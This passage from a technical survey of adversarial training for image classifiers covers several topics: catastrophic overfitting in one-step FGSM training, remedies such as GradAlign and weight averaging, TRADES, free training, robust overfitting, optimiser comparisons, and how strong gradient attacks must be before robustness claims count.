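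Tramèr and colleagues tested the method by transferring several attacks from networks not used in training and recording the worst error rate.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
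| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method reduced errors on transferred attacks but slightly lowered clean accuracy, and the Inception ResNet v2 model trained with it won the first round of a 2017 competition on such attacks. Errors on white-box one-step attacks rose, partly because the networks were trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from their own gradients. Those gradients also became more informative. For Inception v3, the approximation ratio recovered from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three.

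But the networks remained about as vulnerable as before to white-box attacks with several gradient steps or a random first step. The inner maximisation requires the worst alteration at the *current* weights, and examples from fixed networks are only a substitute for it. Training on them removes weaknesses that the current network shares with the fixed ones, but may leave others. Examples from the current network don't solve this problem because they still come from a one-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also covers only future attackers that are not much stronger on average than those used in training. A PGD attacker with full access is much stronger, and Mądry and colleagues noted that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for these networks.

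### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training sometimes fails, and the failure can be very sudden. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) observed that a network could become fairly robust and then lose all its robustness to PGD within one or two epochs (passes over the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell to 0% even on the training images, while the network kept resisting FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

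Their remedy was to start each FGSM step from a random point η in the box, as PGD training does, and clip the result:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ordinary FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. A random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255 it fell back to 0.00%. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

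Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their own random-step attack. It reached over 90% accuracy on that attack but only 18.0% under PGD. With α = ε/2, their attack can only change a pixel by −ε, 0 or ε in total. The method of Wong and colleagues differs by using a uniform random start, which also produces values in between. In a comparison over ten MNIST runs, the older method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with wide variation between runs, and the newer one averaged 86.2%.

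One-step training can produce genuine robustness. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks trained with a budget of 0.3. At a smaller budget of 0.1, the solver proved that no allowed change could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Because this is a proof rather than a failed attack, misleading gradients cannot explain it.

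### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by changing PGD training so that every perturbation ended at a corner of the box, with each entry at −ε or ε, as FGSM's perturbations do. If variety were essential, this version should have collapsed, but it reached 50.6% robust accuracy, about the same as ordinary PGD training.

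They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Part of the gradient step cancels the random move, and clipping removes any excess. For an image with d pixel values, the typical (root-mean-square) length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and the recommended step size α = 1.25ε, the perturbation has an average length of about 0.89ε√d. Plain FGSM's perturbation always has length ε√d, so at a budget of 8/255 the random start acts like shortening the FGSM step to about 7/255. A linear approximation is usually better over shorter distances, which makes the one-step attack more accurate. With early stopping in both cases, training with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start.

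Shortening the perturbation with a random start only delays the failure until larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. On ImageNet, it may even hurt. At a budget of 6/255, plain FGSM training had 20.6% robust accuracy, while the random-start version had 0.1%. The ImageNet comparison took too much computation to repeat over many runs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not explain why the two datasets gave opposite results.

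### Gradient alignment

The one-step attack relies on the input gradient staying nearly constant across the box. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. During one collapse on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD.

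Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, and it also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

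Ω(θ) = E[ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

where η is uniform random noise in the box. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. A weight λ sets its strength, from 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 to 2 at 16/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts at the budget used in training.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
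|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at the larger budget, so the problem is not limited to one-step attacks. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through the input gradients. Since the penalty only aligns gradients with those at random nearby points, it could in principle have concealed adversarial examples elsewhere. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, models trained with GradAlign had 44.5% accuracy at 8/255, and those trained with a random start had 42.8%. Both scores were a few points lower than under PGD, which gives no sign that GradAlign was hiding weaknesses.

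### Newer accounts of the cause

Low gradient alignment explains why FGSM stops working, but not why further training doesn't correct the problem. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. From one checkpoint to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights maintained 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

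Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the one-step attack at each point. Robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. A nearly flat loss provides almost no gradient to pull the weights back. This looks like the degenerate minimum in practice, since a robust and a fragile network have nearly the same one-step loss, with no loss barrier between them.

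The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. The training protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability on wrong classes. With ten classes and the smoothing strength Pan used, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, and random guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a 7.5% change would be a noticeable part of that range.

Before robustness dropped, there was a short warning period of 200–300 batches in which the cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Weak tests would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was succeeding.

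*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen answer. On this view, the network overfits by learning the one-step perturbation as a trigger, which resembles label leaking.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed networks had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. It also found a similar loss in robust overfitting, the slower decline in test robustness that also affects PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had treated the two as separate problems, because GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse but robustness still declined with longer training. The loss of shared features could just as easily be a result of the collapse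 as its cause.

Starting from a pretrained network may also affect whether FGSM training fails. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM training stayed stable at budgets below 24/255 when it adjusted only the bias terms of a pretrained network. A network trained from scratch collapsed at 8/255. This fine-tuning both starts from useful features and changes few weights, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

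### How well the remedies work

*SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies into random noise, extra penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses none of these and changes the norm used to construct the training attack. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, however small its gradient. Under an ℓp norm with finite p, values with small gradients move less.

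Methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks and training schedules differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods with the same network and settings. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of them, with training times for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. The guarded method in the last row comes from Pan's later paper, which used the same protocol.

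| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 min |
| Pan's guarded method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 63 min |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Both nearly match PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time, but NuAT fails badly on CIFAR-100. The scores understate how severe collapse is because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM's 37.3% therefore comes from a network saved before it collapsed.

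Pan's method combines one-step training with penalties that keep the outputs on clean and altered images close together. Without further protection, half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan added a guard that replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

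The guard works only if the average is still undamaged when the guard resets to it. It failed with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted too. A late reset can fail for the same reason. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of ten points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Another run of the unguarded method lost its robustness on the test set while its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high. The guard relies on that held-out score, so it would not detect such a collapse.

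## What do the later training methods change?

Since 2017, researchers have changed the loss, the attack, the weight update and the training images in PGD training. Several of the reported gains shrink when researchers compare the methods on the same network, stop training at the best point and test with stronger attacks.

### TRADES: a separate penalty for robustness

PGD training uses only the loss on altered images, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the robust error in two:

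robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that an allowed alteration can push across a decision boundary. Reducing clean error can increase boundary error. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50% each.

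Their training method, TRADES, replaces the two errors with smooth losses:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and D measures how far apart two lists are. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ) over the classes. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A network gives them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after the worst alteration. The clean loss is 0.357 and the divergence is 0.097. The divergence makes up 21% of the total loss with β = 1 and 62% with β = 6.

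The second term does not use the label. A network that gives the same wrong answer before and after the alteration is not penalized by this term, so only the clean loss trains it toward the right answer. The attack must start from a slightly shifted image, because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues derived this loss from a bound for two classes, where the sign of a score f(x) decides the answer:

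robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + E[ max over δ in S of φ(f(x) · f(x + δ)/λ) ]

R* is the lowest possible clean error, the excess clean loss is how far the clean loss is above its minimum, and ψ⁻¹ converts that excess into extra errors. The loss φ is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative. If an alteration changes the answer, f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ of that product is at least 1. The average of φ is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

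The actual training loss drops ψ⁻¹ from the bound and, with more than two classes, moves λ outside the loss, where 1/λ becomes β. PGD also only approximates the maximum. The bound therefore motivates TRADES but doesn't guarantee that a trained network is robust, and the best β has to be found by experiment. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

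| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

A larger network trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only to 56.4%. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the organisers tested defences against other entrants' best attacks.

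Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage over PGD training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both methods, trained with the same settings, as baselines for their own method. WRN-34-10 is a wide 34-layer network, the same type that Zhang and colleagues used for their best result.

| Network and training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
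|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.0% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| WRN-34-10, PGD | 87.6% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 86.4% | 52.7% | 49.3% |

The gain of one to three points remains under AutoAttack, but it is much smaller than the original ten points. PGD tests can also overstate the robustness of TRADES models, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines.

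### Giving the attacker a different goal

In TRADES, the attack still maximises a smooth loss and, as in the earlier three-class example, the highest loss doesn't always mean an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trace this to the direction of an inequality. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It makes sense for the defender to minimise cross-entropy, because the error can't exceed the bound. But raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise the error, so an attacker can maximise the loss without causing any errors.

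They therefore give each side its own objective, which makes the game non-zero-sum: the attacker's gain is no longer the defender's loss. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class j beats the correct class y:

Mⱼ(δ) = f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ

where f gives the network's raw score for each class. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed alterations is positive, the alteration that reaches it is an adversarial example. If it isn't positive, no allowed alteration makes a wrong class win. With only two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^M), which rises whenever the margin M rises, so both goals lead to the same alteration. The argument matters only with three or more classes.

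The BETA (best targeted attack) algorithm runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the alteration with the largest margin. Training then updates the weights using that alteration. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. The searches can stop at local maxima, so the guarantee for the exact maximum doesn't apply to the algorithm.

BETA works about as well as other good attacks. With 30 steps, it brought the accuracy of nine leading CIFAR-10 networks to within 0.17 percentage points of the AutoAttack result, but an existing targeted attack with 30 steps did at least as well on all nine. BETA's effect on training is more distinctive, though it appears mainly in the later stages.

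### Reusing the backward pass

Seven-step PGD training needs eight forward and backward passes for every weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed most of that cost by using each backward pass twice. One pass can produce the gradient for the image and the gradient for the weights together. Free adversarial training repeats each batch m times in a row and does the following in each repeat, as Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, set out:

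1. Compute both gradients, ∇ₓL and ∇_θL, at the current altered image x + δ.
2. Update the alteration: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε).
3. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θL.

In free training, the alteration carries over from one repeat of a batch to the next, so it builds up over several steps as in PGD. Seven-step PGD training for 80 epochs needs as many passes as 640 epochs of ordinary training. Free training for ten epochs with eight repeats per batch makes as many weight updates as that PGD training, but needs only as many passes as 80 ordinary epochs.

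Free training saves computation but makes the inner maximisation less exact. PGD training keeps the weights fixed while it searches for an alteration, whereas free training updates them at every attack step. Each update uses the alteration from before that step, so the network trains on weak attacks in the early repeats.

Shafahi and colleagues reported that free adversarial training gave robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with little more computation than ordinary training. They also trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on four graphics processors, and it had 40% accuracy under PGD. Tests with AutoAttack found some loss of robustness compared with PGD training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack of 41.5% for a free-trained network and 44.0% for a PGD-trained one,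 with similar clean accuracies of 86.1% and 87.1%. The networks came from different research groups, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training usually does little harm to an ordinary classifier's test accuracy, but it can substantially reduce the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Robust accuracy on the test images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

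Robey and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of each run, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested each checkpoint with five attacks, and the table gives its lowest accuracy under any of them.

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
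| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At their best checkpoints, all four networks are within two points of each other. For PGD training, the choice of checkpoint makes more difference than the choice of method. If the last PGD checkpoint were compared with the best TRADES checkpoint, TRADES would appear almost four points better, but that gain would come from stopping earlier.

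Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting. The trainer sets some labelled images aside, attacks them during training and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on these images closely follows robust accuracy on the test images, so the trainer can choose the weights without using the test images. They also found robust overfitting in publicly released ImageNet models, which benefited greatly from early stopping.

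BETA training hardly overfits, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. Their experiment doesn't establish that cause, because BETA also runs nine searches per image, and its attacks may be stronger for that reason alone. Altering how the weights change during training can also prevent robust overfitting, even with the same attacker objective.

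### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and nudges it towards the current ones after each update:

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.999, the copy θ̄ averages over roughly the last thousand updates. Training continues with θ, but the tester uses θ̄, so a brief bad stretch in training has little effect on the final model. Pan's experiment with one-step training isolated the benefit of averaging, because the averaged weights stayed robust while the current weights from the same run lost their robustness.

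A second approach looks for weights that stay good when they move slightly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added a small worst-case change v to the weights:

min over θ of max over v in V of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The set V limits the change in each layer's weights to a small fraction of the overall size of those weights. The trainer first attacks the images, then temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the weight gradient at that point, returns to the original weights and applies the gradient. If the loss rises steeply around the current weights, this gradient tends to push them towards a flatter region. The idea is that a network in a flat region depends less on details of particular training images.

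*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) varies the size of the weight perturbation v to separate its effect on the best robust accuracy from its effect on robust overfitting. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but larger ones lowered it significantly, apparently because the network used capacity to resist weight changes. Most of the method's gain came from suppressing robust overfitting.

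Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses nearly the same procedure, and Yan and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They trained WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser, robust accuracy fell from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 37.2% at the last. With SAM, the corresponding figures were 46.1% and 46.2%. SAM improved robust accuracy by nine points at the last checkpoint but by only two at the best.

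SAM didn't improve peak robustness on every type of network. On ViT-B, a vision transformer that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other, SAM's best robust accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 31.0% for SGD. By the last checkpoint, SAM was ahead, 28.5% to 26.2%. SAM also needs an extra forward and backward pass per weight update, but this matters less in adversarial training because the attack already takes many. With ten attack steps, the total rises from 11 forward-backward passes to 12, or about 9%.

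### Changing the optimiser

Yan and colleagues mainly studied Muon, an optimiser that many developers now use for large models. SGD with momentum keeps a running sum M of past gradients and moves the weights against it. Muon first replaces M with the nearest matrix that treats all directions equally. Any matrix can be written as M = PΣVᵀ, where the entries on the diagonal of Σ, the singular values, give the strength of M in each direction. Muon sets all nonzero singular values to 1:

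U = PVᵀ, W ← (1 − ηλ) · W − η · U

where W is one layer's weight matrix, η is the learning rate and λ is weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights. If M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. Muon avoids computing P and V directly. It scales M down and repeats X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds.

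The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint. It includes results for AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. ViT-L is a larger version of ViT-B, and WRN-34-20 is a wider version of WRN-34-10.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
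| WRN-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon beat AdamW in every comparison, but it beat SGD only on the two wide convolutional networks. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained against two types of budget together and tested on 2,000 images. SGD again beat Muon, 22.2% to 19.0%.

The Muon-trained WRN-34-10 was also more robust than the SGD-trained one under other white-box attacks, by 2.9 points under 100-step PGD and by 2.5 points under a 100-step attack that maximises a margin instead of cross-entropy. The AutoAttack scores provide less independent support because, for all three optimisers, they match the APGD scores to two decimal places. APGD is a PGD attack with adaptive step sizes and is only one part of AutoAttack.

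The SGD networks may have been poorly tuned. Robust accuracy fell as the convolutional ones grew, although Mądry and colleagues had found that extra width helps. Gonçalves and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-10 with SGD, using the same number of epochs, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1.0, used a different schedule, and reached 48.2% under AutoAttack. That is higher than Muon's 46.7%, so a weak baseline could account for much of Muon's advantage.

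*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* proves that Muon keeps each layer's largest singular value below a ceiling, which limits how much the layer can amplify a small change in its input. The ceiling was about 2,200 in these experiments, but the largest singular values stayed below about 55 with every optimiser, so the ceiling never constrained them. Muon still overfitted. On WRN-34-10, its robust accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.8% by the last checkpoint.

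### More images

Robust overfitting suggests that the amount of training data limits robust accuracy more than it limits clean accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' SGD run on WRN-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5% while robust accuracy fell by seven points.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 1,000 values, each equal to 0.1 times the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simple learner multiplies each training image by its label and uses the average as its weights w. With few training images, noise leaves an error in every weight. These errors mostly cancel in the weighted sum on clean test images. But an attacker with budget ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and errors in the weights tend to increase that norm whatever their signs. The table gives the approximate accuracy at ε = 0.05.

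| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.1% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 94.3% |

Going from 100 to 400 images adds about one point of clean accuracy but more than nine points of robust accuracy. Deep networks are far more complicated, but their weights can also be accurate enough for clean images and too noisy for attacked ones.

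The extra images don't need human labels. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the second term of TRADES can use unlabelled images directly. Robust self-training, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines with TRADES, also gives them labels for the first term. The trainer first fits an ordinary classifier to the labelled images and uses it to label the extra ones. A new network then minimises

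(1 − ρ) · (average TRADES loss on labelled images) + ρ · (average TRADES loss on extra images)

where ρ sets the weight of the extra images. For these images, the divergence term compares the new network's output on the altered image with the *ordinary* classifier's output on the clean one. The ordinary classifier is a useful teacher because it is usually more accurate on clean images than a robust one, though the new network also learns from its mistakes.

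Extra images can also come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those it was trained on. Even if it is trained only on the classifier's own training set, with no new photographs, it can help by generating variations that fill the gaps between the existing images. These variations make it harder for the classifier to lower its loss by memorising individual images.

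One of the networks Robey and colleagues attacked was a WRN-28-10 from *Improving robustness using generated data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021). It kept 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 15 points more than the WRN-34-10 that Gonçalves and colleagues trained with PGD on the standard images. This gain is larger than any that TRADES, BETA or Muon showed over PGD training with SGD in the comparisons above, and it was measured with a strong attack. But the two networks also differ in depth and training recipe, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the generated images.

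## How strong must an attack be before its failure counts as evidence?

The strength of a gradient attack depends on the number and size of its steps, the number of random starts, the loss function, and whether the attack is targeted, meaning that it aims at one particular wrong class.

### Steps, step size and restarts

Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and starts against their PGD-trained MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3.

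| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Extra steps help partly because they let the attack reach more of the allowed range. With a step size of 0.01, 40 steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, but the range is 0.6 wide. A value that starts near one edge can't reach the other in 40 steps, since crossing the full range takes 60.

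The same group released networks for others to attack, to see how much further accuracy could fall. On the leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 92.52% with one start and 89.62% with 50. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, so almost four years of attempts lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 percentage points. In *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04% with one start and 45.21% with ten restarts, and an attack from August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%. On these two networks, PGD with restarts was already close to the best attacks anyone found.

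On other defences, the same settings can decide whether a network looks robust at all. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested an ensemble of networks trained to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, using an attack with ten steps, each one tenth of the budget. The table shows the results as the attack improved.

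| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

In the original evaluation, PGD did worse from a random start than from the unaltered image, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that the attacks hadn't converged. Ten steps of ε/10 cover a distance of ε, which is just enough to reach either edge of the box from its centre but not enough to reach the farther edge from any other starting point.

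Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy further, but restarts and a different attack reduced it from 10% to zero. That attack starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. More steps can therefore stop helping long before an attack has found every error.

### Why cross-entropy can stall

A network's raw class scores, or logits, become probabilities through pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is then

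∇ₓCE = (pᵧ − 1) · ∇ₓzᵧ + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

where y is the correct class. The first term lowers the correct class's score and the others raise the scores of the wrong classes. All of them shrink as the network becomes more confident.

If the correct logit is 20 above its nearest rival and much further above the rest, the wrong classes have a combined probability of about e^(−20), or 2 in a billion. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the closest number below 1 is about 60 billionths away, so the computer rounds pᵧ to exactly 1. The first term becomes zero, and the attack no longer pushes the correct logit down. The rival's tiny probability is still a valid 32-bit number, so its term stays nonzero until the gap grows to about 100. Then that term rounds to zero too, and PGD stops moving because the sign of zero is zero.

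Some defences produce gaps this large. One that Tramèr and colleagues examined is trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which left the top logit near 0 and the others near −200. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss. An attack that used the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while one that used a different loss reduced it to 0.0%.

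Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can make a network harder to attack without making it more robust, because the top class never changes. In another CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and Croce and Hein made PGD much more effective just by dividing the logits by a constant. Rescaling isn't always enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that it lowered the Max-Mahalanobis defence's accuracy only from 24% to 18%, while an attack that aimed directly at the points the network uses to represent each class brought accuracy below 0.5%.

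### Losses that compare scores

The margin loss avoids probabilities altogether. It is the largest of the margins that BETA uses:

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − zᵧ

Its gradient doesn't fade as confidence grows. But its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

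DLR = −(zᵧ − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If every logit z becomes a·z + b, with a positive, the b cancels within each difference and the a cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The table shows this for three classes, with the correct one first.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
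| (6, 4, 1) | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| (60, 40, 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.4 |

Across 43 networks, the same attack reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

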